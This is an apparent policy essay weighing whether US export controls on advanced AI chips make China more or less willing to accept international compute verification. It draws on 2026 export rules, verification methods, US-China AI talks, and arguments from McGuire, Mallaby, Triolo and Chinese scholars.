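# Does denying China advanced chips make it more or less willing to accept AI compute verification?

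## What chip denial and compute verification are, and where both stand

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips. The Netherlands and Japan restrict the sale of machines that make such chips. Over the same years, researchers and some officials have discussed agreements between states to limit how far, or how fast, they develop AI. Each state that signed one would want to know whether the others were complying. Most proposals for verifying this start with chips, because a country's stock of them limits the AI systems it can build. A serious agreement would probably require China to let outsiders count the kind of chips that the United States refuses to sell it. Among people who study the problem, some expect the pressure of the restrictions to make China more willing to accept verification, some expect it to make China more secretive,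 and others think China's willingness depends on something else.

*Chip denial* means restrictions that keep advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing power from Chinese buyers. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the computing power they supply. *Compute verification* means checks by another state or an international body on how many AI chips a country has, where they are, or what they are used for. Verification is *intrusive* when it needs access to a state's territory, facilities, machines or records, rather than only observation from outside.

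### Why governments control chips, and would count them

Developers of a large AI model need algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms spread through papers and the engineers who know them, and anyone who has a dataset can copy it, but compute comes from chips, which are physical goods. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of accelerators or more, which are processors designed for the arithmetic in AI models. The buildings that house them draw as much electricity as a town.

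Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A government with influence over a handful of firms can therefore cut off a buyer, which would not work with software.

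The same facts help an inspector. Chips come from a small number of factories and carry serial numbers, and a developer who wants to train a large model has to gather many of them in a few places. Counting the chips gives an upper bound on the training a country can do in a given time, but it doesn't show how the chips are used. The same processor can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, so some verification methods also check what the chips are doing.

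Denial and counting differ for chips that China makes itself, such as Huawei's Ascend line. An American exporter's records cover every chip it has sold but no chips from Chinese factories.

### The American controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules' history as a steady expansion, "albeit in fits and starts".

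The first rule, of October 2022, required a licence to sell China chips above set levels of both computing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth. It also covered tools for making advanced chips and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese plants make such chips. Nvidia then designed versions of its chips for China with slower chip-to-chip links, which put them just outside the limits. In October 2023 the agency dropped the bandwidth test, measured chips by processing performance instead, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

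In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and added controls on the trained parameters of certain AI models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Another rule from January 2025 stayed in effect, which required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was meant for a data centre, and so needed a licence, unless the designer was on an approved list or the factory could show otherwise.

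Policy on the chips themselves then loosened somewhat. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again, and later began to license the more powerful H200. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

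All of these controls applied to shipments. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and use it over the internet. The latest step deals with renting. It is an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it, and it came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains four main changes:

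- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because the agency sees a high risk that they will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
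- Chip factories have fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is for a data centre.
- The AI Diffusion Rule, which no administration ever enforced, formally disappears.

The threshold for "significant" compute is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, in one data centre or in several that operate as a linked whole, according to Morrison Foerster. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800, which puts the threshold at roughly 760 H200s. Clusters that train leading models are much larger than that, so the threshold covers any attempt to rent compute on their scale, but it would still let a Chinese firm rent enough for a modest research project.

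The control also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its hardware for European customers needs a licence if it later leases that hardware to a Chinese company above the threshold. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt because the agency judges that they do not pose the same threat. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The comment period runs into January 2027, so details may change.

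The rule requires data centres, foreign factories and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which creates new checks on Chinese use of compute. Private companies outside China carry out these checks, without the Chinese government's consent or participation. The checks help enforce denial, but an agreement to limit AI would need checks inside China.

### Ways of checking compute

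The methods below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | How it works | What China would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | A state watches from outside, with satellites that pick out data centres by their construction, cooling and power supply, and with signals intelligence | Nothing |
| Chip registry | Makers, sellers and owners report each chip's serial number, and every change of hands, to a common record | Reports by Chinese companies or the state |
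| Location verification | A chip sends signed replies to servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Chips that report to a foreign party |
| End-use check | Officials of the exporting government visit a buyer and compare the goods with the licence | A visit to a named buyer |
| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count the chips in a facility, look at how cables link them, and compare both with a declaration | Repeated entry, including to halls full of Chinese-made chips |
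| Workload monitoring | Software or attached devices record what the chips compute, and inspectors test the declared use against the record | Standing access to machines or their records |
| Chip-factory inspection | Inspectors follow silicon wafers through a plant and reconcile its output with the registry | Entry to the plants that make China's own chips |

National technical means is an old arms-control term for a state's own ways of watching another from outside. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate from its power lines and cooling plant how much hardware it might hold. But the images don't show whose chips are inside, and analysts may miss a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building.

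Location verification uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore sends it a random number to sign with a secret key stored in the hardware. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the signed number comes back in five milliseconds, the chip is not in Shanghai. A slow reply proves less, since network delays could also explain it. The method also fails if somebody can extract the key and sign from another machine.

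In one of several designs for workload monitoring, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and deposits a digital fingerprint of each. An inspector later repeats a randomly chosen stretch of the training to check that it leads from one saved copy to the next. A developer who had used the chips for something else would have trouble producing a record that passed. But a person, or a machine that both sides trust, has to handle the model and its data to run the test. A large part of the objection to each monitoring method is what it would reveal about a country's AI industry.

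Factory inspection covers a gap left by chip registries and data-centre inspections, which both miss unregistered chips kept in undeclared buildings. Inspectors who count chips as they leave the factory know how many should turn up elsewhere.

The order in the table is debatable in places. Some governments might prefer an end-use check, which puts a foreign official in a building for a day, to location verification, which requires no visit but continues all year. A seller can make registration, location verification and end-use checks conditions of a sale, but checks on chips that China designs and manufactures at home need the Chinese government's consent.

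### The official talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but outside the trade talks. Bessent led the American side in September. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site about what the talks covered, adds that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had made clear that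 chip export controls were not on the agenda. If that is right, the two governments had separated chips from AI risk before the dialogue properly began.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced two commitments on AI. The countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another session due by November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report reposted by ChinaTechNews, prints the versions that the two governments published. They match almost word for word, but the American version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". Neither passage mentions verification, inspection, chips or compute.

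The incident channel is in a sense a first step towards transparency, but it depends entirely on each government choosing to report. A government could stay silent about an accident without breaking any stated rule. The channel also has no agreed trigger for a report. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Huxiu's commentator says it is unsettled who decides that something is a serious threat to national security.

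Some American officials also wanted the dialogue to go no further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control" over the technology. That would presumably include an inspectorate with the right to count chips in both countries.

Expectations for the November talks were modest in both capitals. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common grading of AI risks, the scope and deadlines of incident reports, and ways to bring more countries into the discussion. The account wanted consequences for a side that failed to report, which was the closest its list came to enforcement, and the list did not include inspectors or chips. On 10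 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another report on ChinaTechNews. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there had been conversations at a technical level but that "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

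The remote-access rule then appeared three days before the leaders were to meet in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent therefore headed both a department that helped write the rule and the American side of the AI talks. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", and its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The leaders still met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026), in the Straits Times report *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes an hour of warm talk amid friction over chips.

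Accounts differ on how much Trump and Xi agreed on about AI. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, so that AI could not launch one on its own, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), on a news aggregator, reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasizes their differences, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control of the technology.

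It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue produced its own text. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri dated 24 November, still describes the session as planned for that month. It argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such duties could one day need checking, but none of the commitments that officials described in September or after Shenzhen gives either country a way to check the other's compute.

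### What "more willing" means

China becomes more willing to accept compute verification if it would accept more intrusive checks for a smaller return. One way to picture this is to ask, for each method in the table, what is the least China would take in exchange for allowing it. That might be access to chips, an equal right to inspect American data centres, or a promise about Taiwan. Denial makes China more willing if it lowers this minimum and less willing if it raises it. It could also lower the minimum for some methods and raise it for others. A government short of imported chips might agree more readily to location verification on the ones it can still buy, but guard its own chip factories more closely than before.

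Lifting the restrictions can be part of what China gets in return for accepting verification, which makes it harder to tell whether denial has made China more willing. Suppose Washington offered to license better chips to Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, and Beijing agreed. The deal would show that the United States could offer enough to get China's agreement, but not that China had become willing to accept less, because without the restrictions there would have been no licences to offer. This distinction may not matter to someone who only wants an agreement, but it matters a good deal for predicting what China would do if the restrictions tightened further or if it stopped wanting the chips.

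Talking, making a pledge and accepting inspection also carry very different risks for a government. Talking takes some officials' time, and either side can stop. A pledge is riskier because a government that breaks it in public looks bad, but many breaches would never become public. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is this kind of pledge, because no outsider can see whether a human made the choice. Inspection gives the other side facts that it keeps even if relations worsen.

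People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another. In November 2026, China condemned the new rule on a Tuesday and received Trump that Thursday. Both events are evidence about diplomacy, and neither shows what China would demand in return for letting an inspector into a data centre. Yet an advocate of denial could cite the visit as proof that tighter controls do not stop cooperation, and a critic could cite the condemnation as proof that they damage it.

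China's silence on compute verification does not amount to a refusal, because China has not received an offer. The September commitments contain no American request for verification, and Kratsios's statement suggests that this White House would resist such checks on American soil.

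## The case that denial gives China a reason to accept inspection

On the leverage view, denying China advanced chips can give it two reasons to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China wants the chips, and the United States could sell them to data centres that admit inspectors. China may also fear American AI, and the further denial sets Chinese developers back, the more China might concede for an agreement that limits both countries.

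People use "leverage" to describe two different bargains. In the first, the United States offers to relax the controls that have made chips scarce in China if China accepts inspection. In the second, the United States negotiates from its lead in AI and offers to limit its own AI in return, so the chip controls can stay in place indefinitely.

Offering to restore China's access to chips in exchange for inspection could work even if China's minimum terms for admitting inspectors stayed the same. Negotiating from a lead depends on those terms falling, so that a China two years behind would accept inspection in return for a smaller American promise than it would demand today.

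### Selling access back

The usual model for the exchange is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which suppliers may sell nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards from an international agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the same rule for chips. An International AI Agency would set standards for how governments regulate the largest AI systems, and the states that control the chip supply would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries the agency found compliant. Checks would expand over the years from a register of chips to random audits and eventually to visits, where inspectors might pick a few racks in a large data centre and look for tampering.

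Chips suit this bargain because they go out of date. A state can store uranium for decades, but an AI developer has to replace its chips every few years to keep up. The seller can therefore supply chips in stages and stop if the buyer expels its inspectors. The buyer would keep the chips it already had but miss the next generation.

Belfield does not expect China to join at the start. An agency of American allies is more likely because of China's rivalry with the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The allies' export controls would then encourage other states to take part. For China, Belfield claims only that the scheme provides "a path for loosening" the restrictions if others can verify China's assurances. That is more than a flat ban provides, since a ban gives China no reward for admitting inspectors.

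Washington has since allowed some of this access outside any agreement on AI. It approved limited sales of the H200 in January 2026, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. If China can get a chip without admitting inspectors, an offer of that chip gives it no reason to admit them.

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested a looser exchange in an interview with The Wire China in May 2026. He had supported the chip controls in 2023. Later, while promoting a book in China for eight days, he had about thirty conversations on AI and found that people raised its dangers without prompting, though his translator warned him that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate. Mallaby wants both governments to review powerful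 models before release and to stop developers from publishing the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model and remove its safeguards. He would not drop the chip controls in advance, but he thinks loosening or removing them is worth considering if it would secure the agreement.

Mallaby also says the controls have failed. If he is right, China would have little reason to accept inspection in exchange for having them lifted.

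Chip controls can fail to achieve their aim and still hurt China. Mallaby judges the controls by whether they kept China from building powerful AI, and he puts China only six months behind. But he also says they deeply disrupted some of China's most important companies. A US negotiator would be glad to trade away controls that hurt China a lot but do little for the United States.

This answer is limited because the two values are connected. Chinese developers want the chips to build better AI and serve more users, which is why Americans who favour denial want to withhold them. And if the controls slow China as little as Mallaby thinks, lifting them may win only a small concession. Mallaby compares his plan to the nuclear regime, but it has China's own officials review new models, and inspectors would have to be added. China might agree to the reviews and still refuse to let foreigners count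 chips in its factories.

Mallaby argued this point with Chris McGuire, who had worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a recorded debate from the spring of 2026. Mallaby complained that the administration had been forced to choose in 2022 between treating China as the threat and recruiting it against terrorists and rogue states that might get hold of AI. By withholding chips, it gave up the second option. McGuire replied that officials had considered joint control but thought it far riskier than a large American lead, and that they did not believe China would cooperate in good faith. When Mallaby contrasted McGuire's "stick policy" with a carrot, McGuire said that rivals could cooperate on safety without giving each other technology. The United States had quietly worked with the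 Russians on locks that stop a thief from arming a nuclear weapon, though the two countries opposed each other on almost everything else. And China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature.

The debate also suggested that rented American compute would be a better incentive to offer China than chips. McGuire acknowledged that renting may have some advantage, since the owner can cut off a Chinese developer at any time, while an end to chip sales takes a few years to have its full effect. He still considered renting a loophole, and the rule of November 2026 has now narrowed it. But if the United States wanted to offer access back in exchange for inspection, a lease would be easier to use than a chip shipment, because the supplier could suspend it the day China turned an inspector away. The lease would open sites inside China to inspection only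 if the United States also made it conditional on entry to Chinese data centres.

### Negotiating from a lead

McGuire's own argument rules out such a sale. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, he led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council, and earlier he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, starts from the premise that neither country wants a terrorist to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help, and that over the long term the two will have to cooperate to prevent it.

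McGuire thinks the Chinese government nevertheless cares more about falling behind the United States. China is about eight months behind in AI and believes it can catch up, and any agreement with real limits would make that harder. So it treats safety talks as a chance to obtain technology. At the 2024 Geneva meeting, he says, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

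McGuire finds the same attitude in China's approach to nuclear weapons. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that Moscow's concessions to Washington helped cause the Soviet decline. Chinese leaders also have no memory of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Moscow and Washington signed their first two substantive agreements within nine months of that crisis.

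McGuire therefore concludes that talks alone will not change China's position, and he sees three ways to change the conditions around them. The United States could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its word. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese leaders' minds. Or it could take the only course he considers responsible, which is to apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls to make the American lead as large as possible.

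The argument that pressure would work rests on how little compute China can make itself. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. (In the debate he said 4 percent, but that compared Huawei with Nvidia alone.) By his account, Huawei's best chip is already about five times worse than Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans imply that it will be 17 times worse in two years. He writes that the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24 if Washington tightened the controls significantly.

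These figures describe production, but Chinese developers use much more computing power than China produces because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the computing power installed in the United States at about six times what Chinese firms will have available in 2027 if enforcement stays as it is. Maximum pressure would target this access to American chips, which accounts for roughly the difference between the fifty-to-one ratio in production and the six-to-one ratio in use.

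McGuire does not derive the 18 to 24 months from the production figures, and the gap depends on more than compute. In the debate he said that Chinese developers also follow American ones through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and that they gain more from it as American models improve. A policy that cut off chips but did not restrict distillation might therefore widen the lead by less than he hopes.

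If the American lead did reach two years, McGuire expects that China would see American AI as a grave danger to its security and would welcome talks that put even modest limits on it. China would have little to bargain with. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, because it would fear that the United States, with its better models, would catch it cheating and retaliate.

McGuire writes that an agreement today would be "impossible to verify". The detection he has in mind for later wouldn't require inspectors, because the United States would do it itself, as it does with satellites. If his argument succeeds, it gives China a reason to accept limits, but not yet a reason to open its data centres.

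One could extend this argument by saying that a weak state that expects punishment on suspicion has reason to want a way to prove its innocence. If American analysts mistook an ordinary new data centre for a secret training site, a report from inspectors inside the building might be the only thing that prevented retaliation. By this reasoning, China would want inspection as protection, more so as the United States became more powerful and more suspicious, and would demand less in return for accepting it. But this works only if Washington would believe a clean report, and McGuire's low opinion of China's good faith gives little reason to think it would.

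Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also favours a wide lead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May during the opening week of the Beijing summit, urges the US government to close gaps in the controls and stop distillation, and says this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic's paper says that productive engagement with China is most likely when the American advantage is large, and that such a lead would give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. The paper discusses cooperation and engagement between experts but does not mention inspection. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, so it would gain from the policy even if China never negotiated.

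Bessent made a related claim the same month. According to the news site Domino Theory, he told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. He did not say what part the chip controls played in keeping that lead. He was also talking about a dialogue on keeping AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, and a government gives up far less by joining such a dialogue than by accepting inspection.

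### Why the two need opposite policies

Washington can offer China renewed access to compute in exchange for inspection, but any access it grants shrinks the US lead. If it withholds access to widen that lead, it can offer only limits on its own AI in return.

Rhodium Group modelled looser and stricter export controls. In the looser scenario, the Trump administration strikes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud firms. The American advantage in computing power peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030, depending on how well China's chipmakers do. In the stricter scenario, the government enforces strict controls and withdraws the H200 licences, and the advantage reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. After that, it depends mostly on Chinese chip output. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 to 1 if output grows slowly, or 5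 to 1 if it grows fast.

Strict enforcement would therefore leave the United States with a bigger advantage in 2030 than selling chips to China would, whether Chinese output grows slowly or fast. But fast growth would cut that advantage from 12:1 to 5:1 in three years, so if the United States wants to negotiate from a lead, it might have to do so soon.

Could Washington do both in turn, first widening the lead and then selling access as part of a treaty? This seems to me the best version of the leverage view

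Scarcity would increase what China would concede for the first shipment of chips, and no sensible negotiator would deliver the chips before China had signed. McGuire rules out such a trade. He wants the dialogue to exclude export controls, and argues that the United States and China should not help each other's AI development, just as Washington and Moscow did not help each other's nuclear weapons programmes. According to the US trade representative, the American side kept chip controls off the agenda in September 2026. As long as that is the policy, Chinese officials have little reason to think that admitting inspectors would bring them chips. Sanctions researchers call this the assurance problem. A state under pressure has to believe that the pressure will end for good if it complies.

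AI Frontiers describes a policy between the two. The United States would tie the performance of the chips it exports to that of China's own chips, aiming for a fixed advantage in compute rather than the largest possible one. Washington could at least attach conditions to a steady flow of sales. But the closer the exports are to what Chinese factories already make, the less China would concede to keep them coming.

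Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign an agreement to slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat works only if Washington would not carry it out once China agreed, so their proposal also offers China access in exchange for its agreement. It conflicts with McGuire's plan on the point that matters most to China, because modest limits on a country with a two-year lead would leave that lead in place.

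### What a leader would gain from limits

An agreement needs both countries to be willing, but a wider American lead gives China more reason to negotiate and the United States less. With a gap of eight months, Americans have good reason to want limits on Chinese AI, while China can still hope to catch up without accepting any. With a gap of two years, China has more to fear, but the United States has less to fear from Chinese AI and more to lose by slowing its own. McGuire explains why China would come to want an agreement under these conditions but says much less about why the United States would still offer one.

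Bessent's remark has the same difficulty. If China would have no interest in these talks when far ahead, America may not have much interest in limits when it is far ahead. The administration's conduct fits this so far. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while American officials discussed them with China. Trump's science adviser has also ruled out anything resembling global control.

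The first of two decent replies is that a lead does not protect the United States from everything it fears. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model two years behind the best American one, a terrorist could still do a great deal of harm with it. Mallaby's case for an agreement rests mainly on this danger, so it would hold even if the American lead were large. But it is a stronger case for an agreement on which models developers may release than for limits on how fast American companies advance, and McGuire expects China to want those limits.

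The second reply is that a leader with a wide margin can slow down without losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. As Rhodium Group summarises the reasoning, the United States can slow its own development only if China slows down in parallel, so the chip controls should be as tight as possible. Anthropic's May paper similarly argues that governments in a close race would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

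This does give the country in the lead a motive for limits. But if American developers slow down for their own reasons, China gets the slowdown without having to admit inspectors. The American lead would give China a reason to accept inspection only if Washington made its restraint conditional on inspection and was prepared to keep racing if China refused. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the race is too dangerous to continue.

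China would also have options other than an agreement. Belfield writes that a state that cannot win a race to advanced AI can accept American dominance, seek an agreement, or threaten coercion, through means ranging from espionage and cyberattacks to blockades and military strikes. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can control the most advanced models, it may put good-enough AI into its factories and military and try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantage. A wider gap makes each of these options more attractive than carrying on as before, and McGuire gives no strong reason to expect that China would choose an agreement.

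His evidence about Chinese attitudes to arms control suggests, if anything, the opposite. Mark Beall reports a similar attitude in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall opinion column that is itself optimistic about a deal. When he told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination after the missile crisis, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Officials who think the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions to a stronger rival would be most wary of making them when China was weakest, which is the position maximum pressure is meant to put it in. The analyst Paul Triolo argues that sharper denial would make even technical talks on safety harder.

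## The case that denial makes China refuse inspection

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called for tighter controls and predicted that cooperation with China would improve once the American lead was large. Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that the paper doesn't explain why work on safety would survive the diplomatic consequences of stricter chip denial. He added, in a passage quoted by Domino Theory, that publicly attributing Chinese progress to illicit copying and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

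In the resistance view, this worry applies to inspection as well as dialogue. People who hold it think denial leads Chinese officials to see AI safety as a pretext for containment and destroys the trust those officials want before cooperating on anything sensitive. Denial also strengthens Chinese chipmakers, whose products come without a foreign seller's conditions, and gives China a reason to hide its compute from anyone who might help cut off its chip supply.

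### Safety as a name for containment

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on the world to "ensure that AI is always under human control", but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) connects Xi's speech to a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Washington had already cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials fear it will use AI safety in the same way.

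Compute verification is especially open to this suspicion because the arguments for counting chips and for withholding them both hold that advanced AI is dangerous and that hardware is the easiest part of it to control. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Triolo writes that researchers worried about the misuse of AI developed the idea of governing it through compute, and that in about 2021 and 2022 the emphasis moved from misuse in general to China in particular. The chip rules of October 2022 followed. A Chinese official who knows this history could reasonably expect a proposal to register chips to lead to fewer chips for China.

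A fair agreement would also count American chips, which would partly ease the suspicion. But the White House has shown no interest in letting inspectors into the United States.

In September 2026, Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay, which asked developers to slow down and called for cooperation with China, but also said that the United States should slow China's progress and keep the chip restrictions. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai suspected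 a commercial motive, noting that the safety rules in one of Amodei's policy essays overlapped closely with Anthropic's business interests.

It is hard to tell how much of this hostility the chip controls caused. Amodei also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, which would have annoyed Beijing anyway. Trump rejected a slowdown too, though the United States was not being denied chips. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) attributes a more general Chinese scepticism about runaway AI partly to confidence that the state could pull the plug, black out the internet and detain the people responsible.

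The criticism of Amodei was not a refusal to talk either. The day after the foreign ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that China and the United States should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

### Whether export controls count as AI safety

Zilan Qian, who writes about AI policy, has objected to describing export controls as safety work. Silicon Ranch's blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* summarises her essay in order to answer it. Qian describes American researchers who showed their work on export controls to Chinese colleagues, or assumed that those colleagues supported the policy. She argues that equating export controls with AI safety damages the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She explains the disagreement with a proverb, "your butt decides your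 head", meaning that people's views depend on their position.

The reply defends the label but accepts much of the complaint. It argues that powerful AI becomes more dangerous as it spreads, so controls that limit its spread reduce the danger. But controls also determine who gets to keep the technology. American researchers tend to assume that the United States and other democracies should keep it, and they should not expect Chinese researchers to agree.

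The author argues that denial need not prevent cooperation, because different organisations can work on each. The US government and the think tank RAND work on export controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, talk to Chinese developers. A Chinese engineer who resents the controls has no particular reason to resent METR. Some of this engagement, including work on companies' safety frameworks, succeeded while the controls were in force. The author also thinks it condescending to suppose that Chinese companies would take no precautions without Western help.

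This answer works well for exchanges between researchers but less well for inspection. METR cannot promise China that Washington won't restrict its chip supply, and a Chinese developer cannot admit foreign inspectors on its own authority. The US and Chinese governments would have to agree to inspections, and the US government also writes the export rules. An international inspectorate could partly separate inspection from export control, though China would still want to know whether the inspectorate's reports reached the US Commerce Department.

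The reply concedes that containment hampers engagement somewhat, and that stopping China from developing today's leading models hampers it needlessly. It suggests that the United States sell China no chips but give Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, with some monitoring for dangerous workloads. The monitoring would be a form of compute verification, carried out in data centres the supplier controls. The author expects China to find the arrangement condescending, but still prefers it to the existing policy.

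### Trust before transparency

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has given the fullest Chinese account of the role of trust. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recalls that Chinese and American researchers spent much of the past decade attending the same conferences and reached some early agreement on principles such as human control. In Xiao's telling, relations changed when the United States began treating AI as a national security matter. Many in China now see the American-led rules as an exclusive club and believe that talk of security hides an intention to contain China. The two governments may both understand a danger and still fail to act on it, because each asks whether any proposal would help the other.

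Xiao writes that people in Western security policy often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more commonly treat trust as "a precondition for cooperation rather than its natural byproduct". When distrust is deep, Xiao adds, Chinese diplomats often judge that formal cooperation on sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit.

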